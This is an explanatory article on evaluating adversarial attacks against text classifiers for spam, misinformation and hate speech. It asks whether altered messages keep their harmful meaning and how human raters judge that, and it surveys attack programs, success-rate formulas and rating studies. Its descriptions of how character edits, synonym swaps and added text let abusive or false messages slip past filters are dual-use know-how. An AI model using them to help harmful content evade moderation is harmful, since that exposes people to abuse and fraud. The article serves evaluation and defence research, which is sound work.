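# Checking that adversarial text keeps its harmful meaning in spam, fake-news and hate-speech tests

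## What is an adversarial message, and why does its meaning matter?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a short, fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media platforms use them to find hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. Many classifiers estimate the probability that a post is harmful and label it "harmful" if that probability is above a threshold, commonly 0.5.

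Researchers check whether a label is right by comparing it with a human judgement, called the gold label. The people who give that judgement vary widely. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three public collections of posts. Five crowdworkers judged each comment in the hate-speech collection, professional journalists sorted the rumours, and three experts read each post from a white supremacist forum. All of these people judged the original posts, and an altered post is a new text that none of them has seen.

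An adversarial text is a message that somebody has altered so that a classifier, called the target classifier, gives it the wrong label. The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photograph led one well-known classifier to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the picture looked the same to people. Writing has no real equivalent. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the makers of a free software library for such tests, points out that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same text. Look-alike letters from foreign alphabets come close, but nearly every other change is visible to readers and may alter the message's meaning.

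### Four kinds of alteration

Character edits change the letters inside a word. *RedHerring Attack* (2025), a study of programs that try to spot altered text, gives its human annotators an example in which "This movie is great!" becomes "This movie is gr8!".

Word substitution swaps whole words, usually for synonyms. The same instructions give the example of changing "You are a horrible person" to "You are a heinous human", on the theory that the classifier may not recognize the word "heinous".

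Rewriting changes the wording of the whole sentence. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010 (it came out in 2007). A language model turns this into a longer sentence, which says that insider reports indicate the film was an American production of 2010. The new sentence keeps almost none of the original wording but still gives the false date.

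Added text leaves the original alone and puts other words next to it, for instance a rude exclamation followed by "peace".

Attack programs often mix these kinds of alteration, and the kind used doesn't determine whether the text keeps its meaning. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a paper on attacks against Google's toxicity-scoring service, discusses negation as one way of altering a comment. Adding "not" to "you are foolish" changes the text by only one word but removes the insult.

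### How a success gets counted

In most experiments, a program alters the message. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys dozens of these programs and describes each by four parts. A goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, a set of transformations lists the changes the program may make, a search method sets the order in which it tries them, and constraints rule out versions the researchers do not want. The program takes a message that the target classifier labels correctly and tries changes until the label flips or the permitted changes run out. In attacks on classifiers, the goal function checks only the label, so the constraints have to ensure that the message keeps its meaning.

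TextAttack gives an example with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before the attack, so the program skipped those. It attacked the other 157 and flipped the label on 128. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the classifier err, is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%. The classifier labelled only 29 of the original 200 reviews correctly both before and after the attack, which gives an "after-attack accuracy" of 14.5%.

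As a formula, for $N$ attempts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

Here $x'_i$ is the altered message, $f(x'_i)$ is the label the classifier gives it, and the bracket equals 1 when that label differs from $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The weak point is $y_i$, the gold label of the *original* message. The formula assumes that the altered message has the same true label as the original, as Roth and colleagues do in their notation, but it does not test this.

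### The basketball problem

Chai and colleagues give the example of an alteration that turns "I want to kill you" into "I want to play basketball". The classifier labels the first sentence harmful and the second harmless, and both labels are correct. But $y_i$ is still "harmful", the gold label of the original threat, so the bracket equals 1 and the attempt counts as a successful attack. A test made up entirely of such alterations would yield a success rate of 100% against a classifier that had made no mistakes.

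The altered sentence lacks the harmful meaning, which is the part of a message that serves the attacker's purpose (the abuse, the false claim or the solicitation). An altered message that keeps this meaning is valid, though what it must keep depends on the task.

Chai and colleagues bring up basketball for a different reason. They argue that a real attacker would never make such a change, because a threat that no longer threatens is of no use to the person sending it. They treat this as a fixed feature of all attacks on text and build a defence on it. When a post arrives, a language model rewords it several times while keeping its meaning. The classifier scores the post and all the rewordings, and the system compares the average score with the threshold. If the post is a disguised threat, the rewordings should be threats too, without the particular disguise that fooled the classifier, and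 their scores should pull the average back up. With $K$ rewordings, the authors derive a floor under the chance of a correct label:

$$P(\text{correct}) \geq 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(K+1)\,\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\delta$ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. More rewordings raise the floor, provided that the expected score lies on the correct side of the threshold to begin with.

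The assumption seems sound for people, since someone who wants to frighten a stranger has a reason to keep the message threatening. However, the altered posts in the experiments came from four attack programs, which have no message to get across and stop once the label changes. The paper's main text does not report that human readers checked whether the altered posts kept their original meaning.

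On the rumour collection, the most successful of the four attacks worked 74.95% of the time against an unprotected classifier. The rewording defence cut the highest success rate to 31.91%, and to 19.68% with five classifiers instead of one. Some of the remaining "successes" may be like the basketball case, where the altered sentence is harmless. The defence cannot help with those, because rewordings of a harmless sentence are also harmless. Averaging over more of them only makes the system more confident in a correct answer that the formula counts as an error. The defence probably does help, since miscounting alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 75% to 20%, but it is much less clear how often a real rumour would still get past it.

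### Do attack programs really lose the meaning?

Programs that generate adversarial text can change its meaning, partly because of how they choose words. Many look for synonyms in a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Opposites are also used in similar contexts, and Roth and colleagues give "fast" and "slow", and "east" and "west", as examples of neighbours. Embeddings adjusted to push such pairs apart work better. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which attacks a classifier of sentiment in tweets, gives the example of replacing "expensive" with "cheap", which would change a human reader's label as well as the classifier's.

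*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a worse result for its own attack on misinformation classifiers. Human raters judged that only 7% of the altered samples kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The team suspects the cause is the language model it used to fill in words, which picks words that fit the sentence grammatically and may well pick an antonym. All the rated samples came from one fact-checking dataset, and nearly all targeted a single classifier that had been hardened against attack, so the 7% figure should not be treated as an estimate for the whole field.

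One repair is to add a second condition to the count. Cen and colleagues multiply each success by a term $H_i$, which is 1 if the original false claim is still recoverable from the rewrite and 0 if it is not:

$$\text{validity-adjusted rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i)\neq y_i\right]\cdot H_i$$

The attempts and $N$ stay the same, but the basketball cases no longer count as successes. In their most extreme set-up, where the rewriting removes or weakens details of the claim, the success rate falls from 78.40% to 0.27%. Removing details is an obvious way to lose a claim, so we shouldn't expect such a large drop everywhere. Still, a reader who saw only the first number would have thought the classifier almost defenceless.

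### What researchers usually measure instead

Papers do not yet routinely apply the second condition when counting successful attacks. Following what it describes as the practice of earlier work, *PivotAttack* (2026) reports the attack success rate separately from the fraction of words changed and a score for similarity in meaning. An attempt that flips the label counts fully toward the success rate, regardless of the other two measures. Some papers go further. *LBA* (2026) had both the language model GPT-4o and human volunteers judge its altered texts, although the volunteers read film reviews, which contain no abuse or fraud to preserve.

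Three of the usual measures need a definition.

Edit distance (in its common form, Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The distance from "foolish" to "foo lish" is 1.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, word by word, according to a language model. Garbled text usually scores higher than ordinary sentences, so researchers use perplexity as a rough gauge of fluency.

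A sentence embedding turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, and sentences with related content get similar lists. The similarity between two lists estimates how close the sentences are in meaning.

Edit distance, perplexity and embedding similarity were not designed to detect a threat or a false date. Roth and colleagues use the example "Save me it's over 100°F". Changing "100" to "102" is an edit distance of only 1 but states a different temperature, while changing "over" to "above" is a distance of 3 and keeps the meaning that matters. Perplexity measures fluency, and a sentence like "I want to play basketball" is fluent whether or not it keeps the original message's meaning. Embeddings come closest to measuring meaning, but Cen and colleagues note that they can miss a change to a single fact, such as a year, in an otherwise similar sentence.

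### Four uses of adversarial text

Whether any of this is a serious fault depends on what the altered texts are for. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) criticize most research for not distinguishing between four purposes.

Researchers use adversarial texts in security work to show that a filter in actual use has a weakness an attacker could exploit. In evaluation, the altered texts stand in for the varied, messy text that real users type. Researchers also use them for explanation, to see which parts of a text a classifier's decision depends on, and for data augmentation, which means adding altered texts to the training data so that the classifier learns to handle them.

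Chen and colleagues say that small changes and good quality matter for augmentation, because the classifier will learn from these texts. An attacker, by contrast, needs to get past the filter and deliver the message. Someone who posts an insult with odd spelling doesn't care that readers notice the spelling, so long as they feel insulted. Chen and colleagues therefore treat fooling the classifier, preserving the harmful meaning (they write "adversarial meaning") and needing few tries as primary goals, and small changes and smooth prose as secondary ones. They still grant that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

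They also surveyed eleven earlier attack papers, three of which included tests on fake news or hate speech. The rest used tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news by topic, where messages have no harmful purpose to lose. In a footnote to their own experiments, they add that attack results are overestimates once validity is taken into account.

The harm done by the basketball sentence depends on which of the four uses it serves. In explanation it may even be informative, since it suggests that the classifier had been reacting to the threat. In evaluation and augmentation it does harm as long as it carries the label "harmful", but a researcher who notices can relabel it as an ordinary example of harmless text. Relabelling can't fix a security test, because the test was supposed to show that a threat could get through the filter, and the sentence no longer contains a threat.

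## What exactly has to survive the change?

The basketball sentence is an easy case because none of the threat is left. Many altered messages lose only part of what the original conveyed, or keep all of it in wording so odd that nobody would take it seriously. Whether such a message is valid depends on which losses matter, and there are at least four views on which ones do.

An attack changes the original message $x$ into an altered message $x^*$. Under the whole-meaning test, all of $x^*$ has to mean the same as $x$. Under the label test, a person has to put $x^*$ in the same class as $x$, such as "toxic" or "spam". Under the harmful-meaning test, $x^*$ has to convey the abuse, false claim or solicitation in $x$, but everything else can change. Under the reader test, the intended reader has to react to $x^*$ as they would have reacted to $x$, for instance by feeling frightened or sending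 money.

The four tests often agree. Suppose $x$ is the false claim "The bridge is closed" and a program inserts "not". This adds only one word, but $x^*$ fails all four tests. It means the opposite of $x$, it is true, it no longer makes the false claim, and no driver will take a detour because of it. Other changes pass some of the tests and fail others.

| Change from $x$ to $x^*$ | Whole meaning | Class label | Harmful meaning | Effect on the reader |
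|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat becomes a mere insult | lost | kept, if the class is "toxic" | lost | lost |
| Unrelated text follows an insult | changed | kept | kept | probably kept |
| Clumsy synonyms fill a phishing email | roughly kept | kept | kept | probably lost |
| An advertisement for handbags replaces one for watches | lost | kept | disputable | disputable |
| "Why" becomes "wherefore" in a text that a classifier sorts by period | kept | lost | none to keep | none intended |

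### The whole meaning

The "wherefore" case comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They define a successful attack as a change that fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints that depends on the attacker's situation. They describe four kinds of constraint: the meaning stays the same, the grammar gets no worse, the original and changed texts share most of their characters, and a reader would not suspect a change.

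Researchers usually want the first of these constraints because two texts with the same meaning should have the same correct label. Morris and colleagues point out that this can fail. In a task that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, "wherefore" means "why" but belongs to the older class. They also give an example where the meaning changes but the label doesn't. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" ruins the compliment, but the line would still count as Early Modern English.

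Morris and colleagues also worry that if a survey asks whether two texts are "similar", people may agree simply because few words differ. Morris's team instead asks whether the changes preserve the meaning of the original, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposes that an attack needs an average of at least 4. Altered reviews from two well-known attack programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

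Requiring a harmful message to keep its whole meaning is too strict, because an attacker only needs the harmful part to survive. If "Lovely weather today. You are a fool" becomes "Dreadful weather today. You are a fool", the first sentence reverses its meaning but the insult is unchanged. More commonly, attackers add text, which can also change the overall meaning without removing the harm. Chen and colleagues altered a collection of tweets averaging 14 words by editing characters and adding harmless text. The altered tweets differed from the originals by more than 1,000 single-character edits on average, yet people who checked a sample of toxic messages found the abuse intact in nearly all of them.

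The test can also be too lenient, at least when people apply it to a long text as a whole. For example, a 300-word email might describe a charity and ask for a donation only in its last sentence. If a program garbles just that sentence, more than 280 words remain unchanged. A rater could fairly agree that the changes preserve the meaning of the original, even though the email no longer asks for a donation.

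### The class label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) begin with a broad definition, under which an altered text is valid if people perceive in it the same "semantic properties of interest" as in the original. These properties could vary from task to task, much as harmful meaning does. But in a footnote they reduce the properties to the class label for classification tasks. They later define validity as keeping the label and cite Chen and colleagues, who actually define validity by harmful meaning.

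Their experiment shows how often a review's recorded label fails to match what readers think the review means. In it, 378 people read short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-substitution programs. They gave 88.78% of the original reviews the label recorded in the dataset ("positive" or "negative"), but only 71.86% of the altered ones. The paper's headline figure is the 28.14% of altered reviews that people put in a different class. Since people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11.22% of the original reviews, the alterations probably account for about 17 percentage points of that figure.

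The participants also saw altered reviews next to their originals and judged whether the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). Two of the programs, Kuleshov and PWWS, both averaged 2.09, close to the answer "somehow". But people gave the correct label to 86.8% of Kuleshov's reviews and only 74.8% of those by PWWS. Kuleshov's figure was not significantly different from that for original reviews, so it did no detectable damage to the label despite doing a lot to the overall meaning. These are averages over different sets of reviews, so we can't tell how often a single review kept its label and lost its meaning. Across all nine programs, those that preserved more meaning also tended to preserve the label, with Kuleshov as the exception.

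Reducing meaning to a label loses little with film reviews. If all that matters is whether the writer liked the film, a positive review only has to stay positive. Classes of harmful text are usually much broader. In their datasets, Chen and colleagues merged hate speech with merely offensive language into one class called "hate". An attack could turn a tweet that abuses an ethnic group into one that just swears, and the label would still be right. Their "untrusted" news class combines satire, hoaxes and propaganda, so an attack could turn a hoax into an obvious joke without changing its class.

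This goes against Dyrmishi and colleagues' own reason for caring about validity. They argue that an invalid text, such as hate speech that readers don't perceive as hateful, has a negligible effect on people because it fails to convey what the attacker intended. A threat weakened to an insult also fails to convey what the attacker intended, but it passes their label test.

The label test is useful because the attack success rate is wrong when the original's label no longer fits the altered text, and a person can check this by reading $x^*$ and labelling it. A correct label may be enough for researchers who want altered texts as training data, or who want to know whether a classifier copes with unusual wording. A security test must also show that the filter would have let this particular threat through.

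### The harmful meaning, task by task

In Appendix C of their paper, Chen and colleagues define validity as how well the altered text preserves the harmful meaning. Changes to unrelated content don't lower validity, however large they are.

The appendix names a harmful meaning for each of five tasks. The last column below lists what a rater would still have to decide.

| Task | Harmful meaning in Appendix C | What remains vague |
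|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | exaggerated and satirical content | whether the tone has to survive, or the false claim |
| Disinformation | inauthentic and untrue comments | whether a fake review has to keep its opinion of the product |
| Toxic comments | abusive language | whether the kind of abuse, its target and its severity have to stay the same |
| Spam | illegal or time-wasting messages | whether the offer, the link or the sender's contact details have to work |
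| Sensitive information | sensitive information embedded in ordinary comments | how exact the information has to be, and to whom it is sensitive |

The misinformation entry in Appendix C mentions only exaggeration and satire, perhaps because much of the data came from satirical websites. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues describe the task more broadly, as finding deceptive or unverified information, including rumours, misreported news and satire. Suppose an attack rewrites a wild hoax in the sober style of a news agency, which removes the exaggeration but keeps the false claim and makes it more believable. A rater who followed Appendix C literally might call the result invalid, while Cen and colleagues, who check whether the false claim is still recoverable, would call it valid. I side with Cen and colleagues, since people who spread false news want readers to believe it.

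The word "time-wasting" has a different fault, because a spam message that has become complete gibberish or an advertisement with an unreadable web address still wastes the reader's time. Both could pass the check, although neither can earn the sender anything.

A rewrite can make sensitive information less precise without removing it. "Her salary is 48,200 dollars" could become "Her salary is around 50,000 dollars" or "She is well paid". All three sentences reveal something about her pay, and Appendix C gives no guidance on how vague a sentence must be before it no longer counts as a leak. Chen and colleagues include private details, company secrets and the strategies of public bodies in this task, so the answer may well differ between documents. For example, a password is useless unless it is exact, while an approximate salary is still embarrassing.

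Chen and colleagues asked people to judge validity for only two of the five tasks, toxic comments and disinformation, because they considered those definitions clear and easy for annotators to understand. That is reasonable for toxic comments if any abuse counts. It is harder to accept for disinformation, which in their data means fake product reviews. One of their two collections separates computer-generated reviews from original ones, and the other separates verified reviews from unverified ones. These labels record where a review came from, which a change of wording can't alter. If a program turns the computer-generated review "This cream is wonderful" into "This cream is dreadful", the result is still computer-generated and inauthentic. It keeps its label and arguably satisfies Appendix C, but it no longer helps the seller who ordered it.

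Most of the vagueness arises because the appendix defines harmful meaning once for a whole task, while an attacker wants to convey something more specific, such as a threat to a particular person or a lie about a particular bridge.

### Tests on two texts and tests on one

Malware researchers have a similar problem, since an altered virus that slips past a scanner is useless to its author if it no longer runs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four things that such an attack has to specify: which changes the attacker can make, what the altered object has to preserve, whether it looks genuine to a person, and whether it survives routine clean-up before it reaches the classifier. The second and third are the ones that matter for validity.

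No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define sameness relative to a chosen list of tests, $\Upsilon$. In the notation used here, the altered object preserves what it should if

$$\tau(x, x^*) = 1 \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

and it is plausible if

$$\pi(x^*) = 1 \quad \text{for every test } \pi \in \Pi$$

A typical $\tau$ runs both programs on the same input and checks that their outputs match. A typical $\pi$ is a person who judges whether the altered object looks real.

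Testing whether meaning has been preserved requires comparing the altered text with the original, whereas an examiner can judge plausibility from the altered text alone, without knowing that an original exists.

Like a test of plausibility, the label test needs only $x^*$. A person reads $x^*$ and labels it, and the researcher compares that label with the one on file. A reader who marks "You are an idiot" as toxic can't know that the sentence used to be a threat. The whole-meaning and harmful-meaning tests also need the original, or at least a record of what was harmful in it. Dyrmishi and colleagues' questionnaire followed the same division, using single reviews for the question about labels and pairs for the question about meaning.

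Pierazzi and colleagues also compare earlier attacks from several fields, and the checks they list for preserved meaning are weaker for text than for software. In one attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, the researchers opened the altered files in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and confirmed that the harmful function still worked. For the attack on text, the entry for preserved meaning lists only the methods of changing the text, which are substituting look-alike characters and swapping words that are close together in a word embedding. These methods give a reason to expect the meaning to survive, but the entry lists no test of whether it did. The evaluation of that attack did include a study with human readers, which Pierazzi and colleagues list under plausibility.

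Text researchers could borrow the idea of a written list, even though they have no sandbox for testing messages. Take the message "You have won a prize. Send 20 dollars to the Green Lane Lottery to claim it." Before anyone alters it, a researcher could write down four questions. Does the altered version $x^*$ still tell the reader that they have won something? Does it still ask for money? Is the amount the same? Can the reader tell where to send it? Two researchers may disagree about whether the amount matters, but the list would make their disagreement specific. For a threat, the list would include the threatened harm and its target, and an altered version that only insults the target would fail.

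### The reader's part

A phishing email can pass every question on such a list and still fail because it reads so strangely that the recipient deletes it. Dyrmishi and colleagues address this with a second requirement, naturalness, meaning that readers believe a person wrote the text. In their view, an attack on a system that deals with people must be both valid and natural to be a real threat.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras quote these two criteria in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025) but object to how researchers have measured one of them. Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues both asked people to judge, yes or no, whether a computer had altered a text. Tonni and colleagues argue that suspicion comes in degrees. A film review with one letter missing looks like a typo, while one that turns "american teen comedies" into "usa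 childish comedies" looks much odder. A yes-or-no answer can't record how sure the reader was about either.

They collected 3,715 ratings of original and altered film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it, without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The original reviews averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. They converted the ratings back into yes or no in two ways. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, people suspected 27% of the altered reviews. If every rating above 1 counts, the figure is 71%, but people also suspected 61% of the original reviews. So a yes-or-no result depends heavily on how suspicious a person must be before answering "altered".

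Tonni and colleagues make this criticism of suspicion and do not dispute the definition of validity, but it seems to apply to validity too. For example, "I will hurt you" can become "You will be sorry", then "You had better watch yourself", then "You are horrible". The threat fades over several steps, so a researcher who records only "kept" or "lost" has to choose the step at which it counts as lost. Chen and colleagues at least gave their raters a middle option for ambiguous cases.

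Tonni and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues about how much the reader's impression matters. This is partly because they have different examples in mind, and each group is right about its own. Chen and colleagues are thinking of someone who posts abuse and doesn't care how it looks. Tonni and colleagues are thinking of fake reviews, which fail if readers dismiss them as computer-written, and phishing emails, whose recipients have often been trained to look for errors.

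*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that the cases differ in whether the human audience cooperates with the attacker. Viewers of an illegally streamed boxing match cooperate, and will put up with odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. When someone posts compromising pictures to harass a person, viewers neither help nor resist, and the victim only has to be recognizable. Security guards are looking for anything suspicious, so an intruder's disguise has to fool them as well as the camera. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real attack in which the change had to be completely undetectable and found no convincing one.

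I think it would be a mistake to define validity by the effect on the reader, even though that effect is what the attacker wants. Most people who receive a phishing email ignore it, so the original often has no effect that the altered version could preserve. Reactions also depend on who is reading. A rumour that fools one audience and amuses another would be both valid and invalid, though its wording and its false claim are the same, and a platform would presumably want its filter to catch the rumour either way. The likely effect is still a good reason to care whether harmful meaning survives, and it can help researchers decide which details must survive and when they also need to check naturalness.

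### When the attacker has no original

All four tests compare $x^*$ with some $x$, which assumes that the attacker started with a particular message and wants to keep it. Gilmer and colleagues show that this is only one possibility. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a copy of a given item with changes that nobody could detect
- a changed version of a given item that keeps its content
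- anything that looks like a real input
- anything that carries a certain kind of content
- anything at all

The second and fourth of these are easy to confuse. A person who wants to threaten a particular neighbour, or spread a particular rumour about a candidate, has to keep the content of a given message. Gilmer and colleagues put email spam in the other group, where the content can change. A spammer can write anything that delivers an advertisement, and often writes it from scratch with the filter in mind. They credit earlier research on spam with the same distinction between spammers who want to get one specific message through a filter and those who would be happy with any.

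This is why the handbag advertisement in the table is disputable. If $x$ advertises watches and $x^*$ advertises handbags, the harmful meaning of $x$ is gone. $x^*$ is useless to a merchant who sells only watches, but works just as well for a spammer who earns a commission on both products. A researcher who wants to measure what a filter would let through from the second spammer will count too few successes if they reject every $x^*$ with a different offer. The label test is too loose for threats and rumours, but it suits this spammer fairly well, provided that raters apply the label "spam" only to messages that could still sell something.

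## How do people rate whether the harmful meaning survived?

Once researchers have decided what meaning a message must keep, raters read the altered version and judge whether that meaning survived. Suppose a program turns "Get lost, you clown" into "Get misplaced, you jester". A rater who sees both sentences can match them word by word and will probably find the insult intact, but one who sees only the new sentence, as its target would, may be puzzled. Researchers have used both designs, which can produce different ratings for the same text.

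### Showing the altered text alone

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve programs on sentiment and abuse classifiers. They paid crowdworkers to read 5,581 of the altered texts, one at a time and without the originals. Five workers scored each text from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "strongly toxic" for the abusive comments. An abusive comment kept its label if its median score was above 3, meaning at least three of the five workers chose 4 or 5.

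About 81% of the altered comments passed in each of the three abuse collections, compared with roughly half of the texts in the sentiment collections. One likely reason is that a single word often decides the sentiment of a short review. In an example from the paper, "the acting is amateurish" becomes "the acting is enthusiastic". A toxic comment may contain several abusive words, so it can stay toxic after losing one.

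This design is close to what a recipient experiences, but it can only test the label, which Asthana and colleagues call a narrow aspect of preserving meaning.

### Showing the altered text beside the original

Raters can see what meaning was lost when they have both the original text and the altered one. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. Raters compared 100 successful attacks from each team with the original claims, on a screen that highlighted the differences. If an attack changed 1990 to 1991, the highlighting would make the change hard to miss, but a rater who saw only the altered claim would have no reason to question the date.

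The drawback is that the original also helps raters decode the altered text, and recipients don't get that help. Still, when one team in the contest used character edits that broke up words, raters labelled a high proportion of its texts "no sense" even though they could see the originals. So people don't automatically read the old meaning into a garbled text, but we can't tell from this how many of the texts they accepted would have baffled a recipient. To find out, researchers could show one group only the altered texts and another group the pairs, and ask both the same question.

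The wording and layout of the form can also push raters towards an answer. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) asked 60 volunteers whether altered texts kept their sentiment, but the form gave a strong hint by showing them the original text and its correct label, such as "positive", before they answered. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), whose material included offensive text, asked five raters whether two texts had a "similar meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). This is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warn against. Their own survey also showed the two texts in random order, so that position didn't reveal which was the original.

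Some studies combine the designs. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) showed raters both texts when asking whether one was a good paraphrase of the other, but only the altered text when asking about sentiment and naturalness. In *CT-GAT* (2023), Lv, Dai and colleagues had raters first decide whether the altered text conveyed malicious intent, then judge how closely its meaning matched the original. Asking about the altered text first lets the same raters answer both questions, because they judge its intent before reading the original.

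### Scales, votes and agreement

Researchers also have to choose a scale, a number of raters and a way of combining their answers. The table compares four studies already mentioned with *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which attacked hate-speech detectors with comments written by language models.

| Study | What raters see | Raters per text | Possible answers | How the answers combine |
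|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthana and colleagues | altered text | 5 | toxicity from 1 to 5 | median above 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | pair | 3 | harmful meaning from 0 to 2 | vote on each text, then an average |
| Lv and colleagues | altered text, then pair | 5 | malicious or not, then meaning from 0 to 2 | percentages |
| Przybyła and colleagues | pair with highlights | 2, and a third if they disagree | preserved, changed or no sense | vote, or the most confident answer if all three differ |
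| Shen and colleagues | altered text, judged against the original | 3 | same target group or not, still hateful or not | percentages |

A majority vote removes some careless mistakes. If each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

For $q = 0.8$ this comes to 89.6%, and a majority of five reaches 94.2%. Both figures assume that the raters' mistakes are independent. If the original text helps all the raters understand a sentence that would baffle its recipient, they will all make the same mistake, and adding more raters won't correct it.

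When raters can choose from more than two answers, a vote can also end without a majority. If three raters score a text 0, 1 and 2, they tie, and Chen and colleagues don't say how they would break the tie. Przybyła and colleagues asked every rater for a confidence score from 1 to 5, partly to break such ties.

Votes hide how often the raters disagreed, so careful studies also report a measure of agreement. Two raters who tick boxes at random will agree on some texts by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this:

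$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Przybyła and colleagues report a kappa of 0.52. If chance agreement was about 40%, their raters agreed on about 71% of the pairs. The other 29% would then have needed a third opinion, which is a lot of disagreement for short factual claims with the changes highlighted.

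Kappa is misleading when almost every text gets the same answer. Suppose two raters each reject a different text out of 100. They agree on the other 98, but chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. A study of an attack that nearly always preserves the meaning should therefore also report the percentage of texts on which the raters agree.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works for any number of raters, and it can treat a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Shen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.788 for their judgements of altered comments. When their annotators labelled the unaltered comments, agreement depended heavily on which model had written them. Alpha was 0.961 for comments by GPT-4 and only 0.610 for those by OPT, an older model.

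Chen et al. and Lv et al. don't report how much their raters agreed. Their average scores may be sound, but a reader can't tell whether a middling score means the texts were ambiguous or the raters understood the question differently.

### Why raters should also see unaltered texts

People don't always agree with the label of an original message, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found with reviews. Asthana and colleagues showed their raters only altered texts, so we don't know how many of the original comments those raters would have called toxic. If it was only 90%, the alterations don't account for the whole 19% shortfall.

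A study can correct for this if its raters also see unaltered harmful texts and ordinary harmless ones. Let $s$ be the share of the harmful texts that they call harmful, $f$ the share of the harmless texts that they wrongly call harmful, and $o$ the share of altered texts that they call harmful. The share $v$ of altered texts that really are still harmful is then

$$v = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

If $s = 90\%$ and $f = 10\%$ (invented figures), a result of 80.7%, like the one for Asthana and colleagues' Hatebase collection, would be corrected to about 88%. The correction assumes that people make mistakes at the same rate on altered and unaltered texts, which is doubtful if the altered ones are hard to read.

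*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) is an early example of mixing original and altered texts. Its five raters labelled a shuffled set of both, including emails from a spam collection, and did about equally well on each kind.

Ratings that compare two texts need a different baseline. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had raters score the similarity of two identical texts, so any score below the maximum was rater error. The researchers suspected that film reviews were too long for people to easily tell whether two copies were the same.

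Researchers can also test the raters. *Elephant in the Room* admitted only crowdworkers who got at least 80% of ten control questions right, and hid one more control question on every page of ten. These checks catch people who click at random, but they don't show what rating careful people would give an unaltered message, so they can't replace a baseline.

### How seven attacks scored on abuse and fake reviews

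The best-known ratings of harmful meaning, rather than overall meaning or class label, come from Chen and colleagues. They compared their own method, ROCKET, which makes simple character edits and adds harmless text, with five existing attack programs, one of which they ran at two settings. For each program, they drew 100 pairs of original and altered texts from two collections of toxic comments and another 100 from two collections of product reviews.

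Three people rated each pair. They gave a 2 if the altered text perfectly preserved the harmful meaning, a 1 if it was ambiguous but might preserve some of it, and a 0 if none was left. The researchers took a vote on each text and averaged the 100 results, so a program can score at most 2.00.

Besides their clear definitions, there may have been a practical reason for choosing these two tasks over spam. On the two email collections, TextFooler, one of the programs, fooled the classifier in at most 0.2% of attempts, which would not have produced 100 texts to rate.

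BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, scored lowest, with 0.35 on toxic comments and 0.45 on fake reviews. Chen and colleagues suspect that it picks very uncommon words. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, scored 0.87 on toxic comments but 1.71 on fake reviews. ROCKET scored 1.98 on toxic comments and 1.78 on fake reviews.

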